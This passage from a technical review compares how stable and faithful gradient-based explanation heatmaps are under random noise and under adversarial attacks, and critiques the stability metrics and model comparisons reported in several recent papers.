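| Size of change | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 |

The plain gradient perfectly predicts the effect of tiny changes. For changes of 0.1, which can cross the point where the slope drops to zero, SmoothGrad has half the plain gradient's infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that as changes to single pixels shrink to zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity becomes the plain gradient. Smoothing can therefore make an explanation less faithful to the slope at a photograph but more faithful over a larger neighbourhood.

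*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also reports results that depend on how faithfulness is measured. Its stabilising method, MeTFA, slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but raised it considerably on measures that take noise into account. The paper suggests that the original explanations may have fitted artifacts that raise scores on the usual measures.

Making the deployed network itself smoother avoids the need for a blurred substitute. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a smoothed version during training. Over ten training runs in each of four image settings, smoother activation functions gave plain gradients that were less grainy on average. These gradients are exact for the network in use, as they are in Dombrowski and colleagues' low-curvature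 networks.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also measure an "explanation gap" between the original network and the substitute that a method implicitly explains. The gap is the difference in expected frequency, which is higher for heatmaps with more fine detail. A zero gap would not prove that a heatmap is faithful, because two heatmaps can have equally fine detail in different places.

### Tests that combine stability with other properties

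Since no single measure is enough, researchers have proposed assessing several together. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separately defines robustness, faithfulness and complexity (the effort a person needs to understand the explanation). Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can measure it only indirectly, using methods that rest on different assumptions and may give different results.

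*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Hanxiao Tan, 2025) proposes that the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction should also most affect the explanation. The test divides a picture into segments of about 50 pixels and hides random combinations of them 5,000 times. Each time, it records the change in the network's confidence and the similarity between the old and new explanations. From these records it calculates how sensitive the prediction and the explanation are to each segment, and the score is the rank correlation between the two sets of values.

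On 1,000 MNIST pictures, almost every method averaged above 0.6. Averages were much lower on CIFAR-10, where the best method was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, at 0.351. Layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 on MNIST to −0.012 on CIFAR-10, although it had been the most stable of five methods in Dombrowski and colleagues' noise test, also on CIFAR-10. The networks differed, but the contrast suggests that a method can be very stable under noise and still score poorly on other tests.

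A constant heatmap scores poorly on this measure. Its similarity is 1 after every change, so its sensitivity values reflect only how often each segment stayed visible. But the same is true of the exact gradient of a linear classifier, which is also constant. Changes in a score depend on the score's slope, while changes in its gradient depend on the score's curvature, so a faithful gradient need not respond to the same segments as the prediction. Tan also found that 21 people tended to prefer the methods with higher sensitivity consistency on ImageNet. However, they rated how informative the heatmaps were, and people can find an unfaithful heatmap informative.

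Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, develop philosophical criteria for trustworthy explanations. Let $z$ stand for an input together with the network's output, $d'$ for the distance between two such cases and $d$ for the distance between their explanations. A method must satisfy both conditions:

$$d'(z, z') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(\Phi(z), \Phi(z')) < \delta$$

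$$d'(z, z') > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(\Phi(z), \Phi(z')) > \delta'$$

A method must explain similar cases similarly and clearly different cases differently. Schuster and Boge apply the same two requirements to networks. A method that always produces the same heatmap meets the requirements for similarity but not those for difference. Scrambling a network's weights tests whether a method gives different explanations for different networks. Schuster and Boge also require several methods with the same purpose to agree, because a single method's results could be artifacts.

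Requiring different explanations for different cases is too strict for linear classifiers, whose gradient is correct but the same for every case. Schuster and Boge require only that distant cases rarely share an explanation, but under a linear classifier distant cases always share one.

Comparing networks also requires a way to decide whether two networks are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing their output probabilities, though they accept that some comparisons may need details of the networks' design. For example, one of Yeh and colleagues' two networks uses the animal and the other uses the caption, but both usually give the same answer when the animal and the caption match. Comparing outputs on such pictures would class the networks as similar and require similar explanations.

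Schuster and Boge defend consistency as the best available substitute for a known correct explanation, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee correctness. Their study is purely conceptual, and they leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness. Researchers could test this directly on datasets such as BlockMNIST, where the location of the evidence is known.

### Judging an explanation of a particular network

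Judging explanations on their own terms can reasonably mean ignoring how well the network performs. If a network mistakes a goat for a gazelle because of the grass behind it, a heatmap that highlights the grass explains the prediction well, even though the prediction is wrong. The heatmap's quality doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or adversarial accuracy.

An evaluation of stability that sets aside accuracy and adversarial robustness must still consider the network itself. SSIM, rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap compare one heatmap with another, so an experimenter can calculate them without knowing which network the heatmaps describe. For a picture of a bird with the caption "bird", a heatmap that highlights the caption could be equally stable for both of Yeh and colleagues' networks, even though it is right for one and wrong for the other.

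Faithfulness also depends on the distance over which an explanation is meant to apply. A stable heatmap can summarise well how a network responds over a larger neighbourhood, even if the network's gradient jumps between nearby inputs. Experimenters who report SmoothGrad results should therefore state the noise level and test faithfulness with changes of a similar size. For the one-feature network at $x = 0.99$, a score of 0.54 is a reasonable summary for changes of about 0.1, but it is wrong by nearly half as a measure of the slope at that input.

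## What random noise measures and what an attack measures

For small input changes, the effect of random noise on the plain gradient depends on the curvature in all directions together, while the effect of the best explanation attack depends only on the most curved direction. A network's gradient can therefore be stable under one and unstable under the other. Some experiments still find that random noise disturbs heatmaps about as much as attacks do. Strong noise, weak attacks and the choice of similarity score can each produce that result.

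### Random and worst-case changes in the gradient

A small change $\delta$ in the photograph moves the plain gradient by about $H\delta$. The Hessian $H$ has $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$, its eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that gives the curvature in that direction. Splitting $\delta$ along these directions gives

$$\|H\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 \, (v_i \cdot \delta)^2$$

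If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, each $v_i \cdot \delta$ is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared change is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|H\delta\|^2\big] = \sigma^2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

Noise of this kind has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker with the same length to spend can put all of it into the direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue:

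$$\max_{\|\delta\| = \sigma\sqrt{d}} \|H\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2 d \, \lambda_{\max}^2$$

Dividing the first result by the second and taking the square root compares the typical random change with the worst case:

$$\frac{\text{typical random change}}{\text{worst-case change}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{d}}, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\lambda_{\max}^2}$$

The number $s$ is roughly a count of the strongly curved directions. It equals 1 if only one direction is curved and $d$ if all directions are equally curved. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has $d = 150{,}528$ values. If $s$ is, for example, 100, the typical random change is about 2.6 per cent of the worst case. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a largest eigenvalue of 50, noise changes the gradient by about 5 and an attack of the same length changes it by 194.

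Attackers usually face a limit on the change to each pixel, but this makes little difference. Noise that randomly raises or lowers every value by $\epsilon$ has the greatest length the limit allows, and its expected squared effect is $\epsilon^2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. An attacker can instead choose the signs to match those of the eigenvector with the greatest curvature. If the entries of that eigenvector look like draws from a normal distribution, this achieves at least 80 per cent of the worst case for that length.

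The two tests can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A has one direction with an eigenvalue of 100 and no other curvature, while network B has 10,000 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes A's gradient by about 1 and B's by about 20. An attack of length 0.01 changes A's gradient by 1 and B's by only 0.2, so B looks less stable than A under noise but more stable under attack.

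The quantities are still related, because $\lambda_{\max}^2$ is never larger than the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Where the formula holds, an attack can have at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical effect of noise of equal length, which is 388 times for this photograph. The curvature penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues used is the sum of squared eigenvalues, so it directly reduces what a test with faint Gaussian noise measures. It also lowers the upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue itself need not fall by as much.

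### Where the formula stops working

A ReLU network's gradient changes only in jumps, so the formula is useful only if the noise moves the input across many small jumps. If there are a few large jumps instead, the average change depends on how many noisy copies of the input happen to cross one.

The formula overestimates the effect of strong noise because its prediction grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while the steepest slope limits the actual change. For the rippled classifier, it predicts that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the gradient by 100, but the ripple can change it by at most 20. The typical random change is about 10, half the maximum, whereas for a photograph with 150,528 values the formula with $s = 1$ puts it at 0.26 per cent of the worst case. Once noise is strong enough to land anywhere on the ripple, an attacker gains little from choosing the direction.

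Trained networks may often be in this position. With the average curvature of Srinivas and colleagues' 18-layer network, the formula predicts that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the gradient by at least 2.7 times its own length, even if only one direction is curved. That change is far too large for a first-order approximation to be reliable.

### The corresponding gap for predictions

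Random noise changes a classifier's predictions much less than an attack of the same size does. In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, the attack moved the score $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times as far as the noise did. Only the part of a change that lies along the gradient affects a linear score, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to nonlinear classifiers and to attackers who can choose the best change only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Such an attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the size of the smallest unrestricted change that flips the label. When $m = 1$, the change is random noise, except that the attacker can choose between a direction and its opposite. When $m$ is 1 per cent of $d$, the attacker needs a change only about ten times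 the size of the smallest one, and it may still be invisible.

Their proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. They measure flatness by the size of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. They tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 pictures for each. For values of $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$, the average length needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. These averages don't include purely random noise, but in one example, random noise had to be clearly visible to change a picture's label from "cauliflower" to "artichoke".

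For explanations, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt{d/s}$, which is about 39 when $s = 100$. The factor for predictions is larger, at 388, because noise moves the score mainly through one direction but can disturb the gradient through every curved direction. This helps explain how noise can visibly alter heatmaps while leaving nearly all labels unchanged.

### Searching for the worst case and sampling at random

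Random sampling can greatly underestimate max-sensitivity. In a photograph with many pixels, nearly all random samples have only a small component along the most curved direction, so the largest change they produce in the explanation is often close to the average change.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the altered pictures whose explanations changed most, combines pairs of them and adds further random changes. It strongly disfavours pictures whose label has changed. Each method used 500,000 samples, and the figures are averages over 100 pictures per dataset:

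| Dataset | Max-sensitivity by random sampling | Max-sensitivity by search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17 |

Half a million random samples therefore missed most of the change that a search found. The search doesn't use gradients and may not find the worst case, so the real gap could be wider.

Huang and colleagues also propose measuring the probability that a random change, drawn uniformly from within the size limit, keeps the label but reduces the correlation between the two heatmaps to below 0.4. When such changes are very rare, they estimate the probability in stages by finding the samples that pass an easy threshold, generating more samples like them, and then raising the threshold. If 10 per cent of samples pass at each of five stages, the overall probability is $10^{-5}$.

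They used both measures on networks with different training. The correlation in the table is the lowest that the search found with the label unchanged, averaged over 100 pictures. The last column converts their natural logarithms to powers of ten:

| Dataset and training | Lowest correlation | Probability under random change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.02 | $10^{-8.1}$ |
| CIFAR-10, slope penalty | 0.01 | $10^{-9.5}$ |
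| CIFAR-10, curvature penalty | 0.08 | $10^{-43.1}$ |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.25 | $10^{-43.4}$ |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.08 | $10^{-9.4}$ |
| CelebA, slope penalty | 0.06 | $10^{-30.5}$ |
| CelebA, curvature penalty | 0.09 | $10^{-43.4}$ |
| CelebA, adversarial | 0.55 | $10^{-43.4}$ |

The estimation stops at about $10^{-43.4}$, so the networks in those rows may differ below that level. On CIFAR-10, the curvature penalty made a large random change in the explanation far less likely, but a search could still find a picture whose heatmap had almost no correlation with the original heatmap. On CelebA, the slope penalty reduced the risk from random changes, but the worst case became slightly worse. This is the clearest evidence from trained networks that the two kinds of stability can change separately.

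Adversarial training improved both measures but lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that classification robustness and explanation robustness are strongly correlated. When they compared explanation methods on 100 MNIST images, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did better on both measures than guided backpropagation and gradient times input.

Random noise could still be harmful for some pictures despite the tiny probabilities. Judging by the column headings, Huang and colleagues averaged logarithms. If half the pictures had a probability of 0.1 and the other half $10^{-30}$, that average would correspond to about $10^{-15.5}$, although the ordinary mean would be 0.05.

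Because a failed search proves nothing, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, look for guarantees instead. They define worst-case stability as the smallest top-$k$ overlap that any change of length up to $\rho$ can produce, and compute a number that this overlap cannot fall below. Their method adds noise to many copies of the photograph and records how often each pixel is among the highest-scoring ones. If $p$ and $q$ are these shares for two pixels, the first pixel stays ahead of the second after any permitted change as long as

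$$\Phi_N\!\left(\Phi_N^{-1}(p) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge q$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, a pixel that is among the highest-scoring in 90 per cent of noisy copies is certain to stay ahead of one with a share of 75 per cent or less. This holds for exact averages, and a finite number of copies requires a further margin.

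That margin made the guarantee useless for a version of SmoothGrad with the usual 50 copies. Each score could be off by up to 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one pixel would have to lead another by at least 0.79. Using 8,192 copies reduced the possible error to 0.031, but the guarantees were still poor until Levine and colleagues replaced the raw gradient values with shares. The guarantees also cover only very small changes. A change of length 0.03, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each by about 0.00008, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 3.9.

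### Testing the sensitivity measures on known cases

In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (December 2024), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested maximum and average sensitivity on cases where they believed they knew the right answer. First they trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple comparisons, on 50,000 synthetic pictures of shapes on textured backgrounds. They could read the exact explanation for each output from the tree's path. Both measures gave 0.000, as they expected.

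They then replaced the explanations with Gaussian random numbers and the predictions with uniform random numbers. They expected a sensitivity of 1.0, but maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They conclude that the measures are unreliable because random explanations do not score as unstable.

The definitions don't support the expected value of 1.0, because sensitivity is a distance and can exceed 1. Two independent lists of $d$ standard Gaussian numbers are typically $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which is about 141 for 10,000 pixels. A result of 0.011 therefore suggests that the software rescaled the distance. If it divided by the picture's Euclidean norm, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and a root-mean-square value of 128, the result would be $\sqrt{2}/128$, or 0.011. Differences in brightness between pictures could then explain the reported spread of 0.003.

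Another cause, according to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, is that the measures consider only altered pictures whose predictions stay close to the original's, which hides instability. But the formulas restrict the distance between inputs and contain no condition on predictions. Even if they did, that condition would not bring random explanations closer together.

The decision-tree test also has a weakness, because an exact explanation need not be stable. If noise pushes a pixel across one of the tree's thresholds, the tree takes another path and the correct explanation changes. A score of zero is right only if the noise left the paths unchanged. The random test still suggests that a sensitivity of 0.011 means little unless the experimenter also reports the value for unrelated explanations.

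### Why noise can look as harmful as an attack

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, report that random changes to an image can appear as strong as established explanation attacks when judged by the usual similarity scores. On ImageNet with SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, changing each pixel by the same amount in a random direction was enough to sharply reduce the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change. They attribute this to the scores, which count small shifts as complete failures.

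Top-$k$ overlap exaggerates modest changes. Suppose the scores of 50,176 pixels are normally distributed around zero, and noise adds an independent, normally distributed change to each score. The table compares top-$k$ overlap, cosine similarity and Kendall's rank correlation, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also uses together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists of pixel scores before and after noise. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

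| Length of change relative to original explanation | Cosine similarity | Kendall's correlation | Overlap of top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

An overlap of about 0.3, roughly what Ghorbani and colleagues found under random noise, corresponds here to a cosine similarity of 0.7. The overlap also cannot fall much further. An attack that moved the explanation ten times as far as the noise in the third row would reduce the overlap from 0.31 to about 0.03. Measured by lost overlap, the noise appears to do about 70 per cent as much damage as the attack, although it moves the explanation only a tenth as far.

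The gap between random noise and an attack narrows further when the noise is too strong for the small-change formula to hold, as in the rippled classifier, or when the attack is weak. One attack that Kamath and colleagues used tries to move the centre of the heatmap, which need not minimise top-$k$ overlap. They also designed an attack to minimise one of their own new scores, but it lowered that score less than the original attack did, so its search must have missed some of the more harmful changes that the original attack found. When random noise matches an attack, that can therefore be evidence that the attack was poor.

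### Similarity scores that allow for small shifts

To see the problem that Kamath and colleagues address, imagine that the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels are isolated dots and that every dot moves one pixel to the right. The heatmap looks the same to a person, but the overlap falls from 1 to 0. Their locality-sensitive scores, called LENS, therefore count a pixel as preserved if one of the new top pixels lies close to it:

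$$\text{LENS}_w = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap N_w(T_k(x'))|}{k}$$

Here $N_w$ adds to each top pixel all its neighbours up to $w$ steps away horizontally and vertically. With $w = 1$, each window is 3 by 3 pixels, and the score in the example is 1 if no dots are lost at the edge. A companion score swaps the roles of the two heatmaps. For rank correlations, each pixel's score is first replaced by the average over its window.

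On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, an attack on Integrated Gradients reduced ordinary overlap to about 40 per cent, but the LENS score with $w = 1$ stayed above 90 per cent. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack had mostly made local changes. But a larger window can only add matches, so the LENS score can never be lower than ordinary overlap, and it also rises for unrelated heatmaps. The study used the top 100 of MNIST's 784 pixels. If those pixels were scattered at random, two unrelated heatmaps would have an ordinary overlap of about 13 per cent and a LENS score of about 70 per cent. A score of 90 is still well above chance, but the increase from 40 to 90 overstates the similarity.

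Chance matters even more with the 7 by 7 windows they used on ImageNet. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 under random changes. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows what the LENS score would be if every top pixel that did not stay in place had moved to a random position, assuming $k = 1{,}000$ in a 224 by 224 pixel heatmap.

| Training and explanation | Top-$k$ overlap | LENS, $w = 3$ | LENS expected with random displacement |
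|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary, DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial, plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial, DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

In five of the six rows, random displacement alone gives a score within 0.04 of the published one. The rise from 0.26 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network is therefore no evidence that the top pixels moved only a short distance. Only DeepLIFT on the adversarially trained network scores clearly higher than random displacement would. The calculation is approximate because the top pixels in real heatmaps tend to cluster, but reports of locality-sensitive scores should still include the score for unrelated heatmaps.

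Kamath and colleagues also try to keep the top pixels from crowding together. They select the highest-scoring pixel, exclude its neighbours and repeat until they have $k$ pixels. For one attacked photograph of a flower, ordinary overlap was 0.14, while spacing the pixels and using 5 by 5 windows gave a score of up to 0.95. Spacing the pixels also spreads their windows over more of the picture, which makes accidental matches more common.

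In a survey by Kamath and colleagues, people saw photographs of flowers with heatmaps computed before and after a change. About 70 per cent of responses agreed with LENS and 30 per cent with ordinary overlap. A response counted for ordinary overlap only if the person preferred the original heatmap. It counted for LENS if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant, or preferred the altered one. Because more kinds of answer counted for LENS, the survey is weak evidence that LENS matches human judgement.

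### Adversarial training on small and large datasets

Kamath and colleagues report that adversarial training made explanations more stable on smaller datasets, including MNIST, traffic signs and flowers, but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones. Their evidence for a large dataset is the ImageNet table, where adversarial training reduced top-$k$ overlap from 0.38 to 0.17 for the plain gradient and from 0.26 to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients, but raised it from 0.29 to 0.56 for DeepLIFT. When similarity is measured with LENS instead, the adversarially trained network also did slightly better than the ordinary one on Integrated Gradients. Whether the advantage disappears therefore depends on the explanation method and the similarity score.

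The type of input change may also matter. The ImageNet results come from random noise, whereas the main comparison of training methods on flowers used an explanation attack. Adversarial training could reduce the largest curvature much more than the total, which would help against attacks but do little against noise. Running an explanation attack on the same two ImageNet networks would show whether dataset size is the cause. Results for attacks on small images also conflict. Levine and colleagues found that standard adversarial training did not produce robust explanations, while Huang and colleagues found a clear improvement on CIFAR-10.

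Bansal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the ImageNet table, because adversarial training made the plain gradients of their ResNet-50 more stable under random noise. Their Spearman correlation covers every pixel, while top-1,000 overlap covers only about 2 per cent of them, so a heatmap can keep roughly the same overall pixel ranking and still lose most of its top pixels. The noise also differed. Calculating both scores for the same heatmaps at several noise levels would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the noise.

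## Whether the three properties rise and fall together across models

Developers usually know a model's accuracy and sometimes its adversarial accuracy, but four recent comparisons of trained models suggest that neither figure reliably predicts how stable the model's explanations are. Models with the same accuracy differ widely in stability, and their stability ranking changes with the explanation method, the type of input change and the similarity score. None of the four comparisons measures accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the stability of gradient-based explanations under benign noise on the same models, so they cannot show how strong the relationship is in general.

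### Medical-image networks with equal accuracy

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on images of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They altered the images by lowering the contrast, compressing them as JPEG files or adding speckle noise, a random grain that is stronger in brighter areas. They also ran an explanation attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 and kept the label the same. They report accuracy on clean and altered images, but not adversarial accuracy.

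All four transformers labelled 93 per cent of the clean skin lesion images correctly. The table shows the similarity, measured by SSIM, between their explanations before and after each change. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. LibraGrad changes how gradients pass back through a transformer, and Repetto and colleagues combined it with Grad-CAM++.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, speckle | AttnLRP, speckle | LibraGrad, speckle | AttnLRP, attack | LibraGrad, attack |
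|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedViT | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| DeiT | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| PiT | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Clean accuracy cannot account for any of these differences. The networks' stability ranking also depends on the test. With AttnLRP, PiT has the second most stable explanations under attack but the least stable under speckle. With LibraGrad, MedViT has the most stable explanations under speckle but the least stable under attack.

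Part of the table supports a link, because the networks there that stay more accurate under speckle also have explanations that are harder to attack, in the same order for both explanation methods. However, the first three accuracies are only one point apart, which is about the standard error for 2,005 test images. The convolutional networks also break the pattern. VGG16 has the lowest accuracy under speckle (0.72), but its SmoothGrad explanations are the most stable under attack (SSIM 0.84). ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 0.73 and an SSIM of only 0.62.

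The networks' ranking also depends on the similarity score. Repetto and colleagues propose an agreement score that averages each heatmap over 3 by 3 windows, rescales it to sum to one, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions from 1. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions that do not overlap score 0. For SmoothGrad under speckle, ResNet-50 has the highest agreement of the four convolutional networks (0.75) but the second-lowest SSIM (0.61), while VGG16 has the lowest agreement (0.51) but the second-highest SSIM (0.80).

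These results have two limits. The averages probably include explanations of changed predictions, because Repetto and colleagues applied speckle to every test image and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The clean accuracies are also too close together to rule out a relationship over a wider range. Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks, but they were testing a measure of stability. The medical results are still relevant to a developer choosing among networks of similar accuracy, where accuracy gives no guidance.

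### One accuracy figure and several orders of stability

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested eleven explanation methods. Ten use gradients, and the eleventh, occlusion, covers patches of the picture. They tested the methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Their data were 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images.

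Kowsar and colleagues used accuracy only to select networks and pictures. A network had to reach an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.80 on a dataset, and only correctly classified pictures counted. They did not compare stability with adversarial accuracy. They measured stability as max-sensitivity. If they estimated it from random samples, it may be much closer to the effect of noise than to a true worst case.

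These are some of their ImageNet results, where lower is more stable. IG-IDGI is a variant of Integrated Gradients that tries to remove noise at each step along the path:

| Explanation | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
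| IG-IDGI | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |

ViT-Base is the most stable network with the plain gradient, CLIP with Grad-CAM, and ResNet-50 with SmoothGrad. Ranking the networks by accuracy gives only one order, as does ranking them by adversarial accuracy under a given attack, so neither can match the stability rankings for all three methods. A single figure for each network therefore can't replace testing stability with each method. Accuracy might still predict stability for one particular method, but three networks are too few to tell.

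Kowsar and colleagues found SmoothGrad the least stable of the eleven methods on all three networks, whereas Repetto and colleagues found it the most stable overall for convolutional networks. One possible reason is SmoothGrad's random sampling, because Kowsar and colleagues used only 25 noisy copies of each input. Another is that they rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so a change in one pixel's score can change the scores of others. For example, if the scores run from −1 to 1, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, but if noise raises only the highest score to 1.5, that 0 becomes 0.4. Neither explanation is confirmed, and the two studies also used different similarity measures and types of input change.

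Kowsar and colleagues conclude that explanation methods differ much more in stability than in faithfulness. On ResNet-50, infidelity ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, while sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.773. But the infidelity scores could be similar because every method predicts badly. An all-zero explanation predicts no change in the output, so its infidelity is the average squared output change, which depends only on the network. Methods that predict only very small changes will score close to this value. Reporting the all-zero explanation's score would show whether that happened here.

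Another of their faithfulness measures, insertion, varied widely, from 0.149 to 0.630 on ResNet-50. Insertion reveals the pixels in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the network's confidence returns. The conclusion therefore holds for infidelity but not for faithfulness in general.

Occlusion's sensitivity of 0 is suspicious. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to occlusion's fixed sliding window, which involves no randomness. But the plain gradient involves no randomness either, and its sensitivity is 0.477. Occlusion also had a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same sliding window.

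### Accuracy, attacks and explanations in cybersecurity

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) is the only one of the four studies to report accuracy, classification robustness and explanation stability for the same models. Its models, which include random forests and XGBoost, detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, while XGBoost adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The output of either model is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A plain-gradient explanation would be a list of zeros, which is perfectly stable but gives no useful information. Rajhans and Khawarev use SHAP scores instead.

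They summarise robustness by averaging accuracy over attacks of increasing size $\epsilon$, up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\epsilon) \, d\epsilon$$

Their Explainability Stability Index uses the average change in the SHAP scores, $D(\epsilon)$:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\epsilon)}{D(\epsilon_{\max})} \, d\epsilon$$

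Dividing by the final change removes all information about its size, even though higher values of the index are supposed to mean greater stability. If the explanation changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, the index is 0.5 whether the final change is negligible or enormous. If almost all of the change occurs at the smallest $\epsilon$, the index is near zero. Rajhans and Khawarev warn that the index is a poor basis for comparing models, yet recommend it for choosing between them.

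The table shows their results for two attacks. ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by changing features slightly, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
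| UNSW-NB15, forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 | about 0.105 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021, forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

Under ZOO, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on every dataset but has a lower stability index. Much of that robustness is spurious, because ZOO finds almost no slope to follow on XGBoost and so changes the features in nearly random directions. Square Attack fools the model easily. The failed ZOO attack is still informative because it resembles random noise. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under ZOO was almost the same as its clean accuracy, yet its SHAP scores changed.

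Under Square Attack, the more robust model has the higher stability index only on the phishing data. The less robust model has the higher index on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021, and the indices are about equal on NF-ToN-IoT. Across all eight models, the correlation between robustness and the index is about 0.3, but without the phishing forest it is about −0.7. (These correlations are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.) Because removing one model changes the sign of the correlation, these results cannot support a general rule in either direction. The index also includes cases in which the attack changed the prediction, so part of the change in the SHAP scores may reflect the new prediction.

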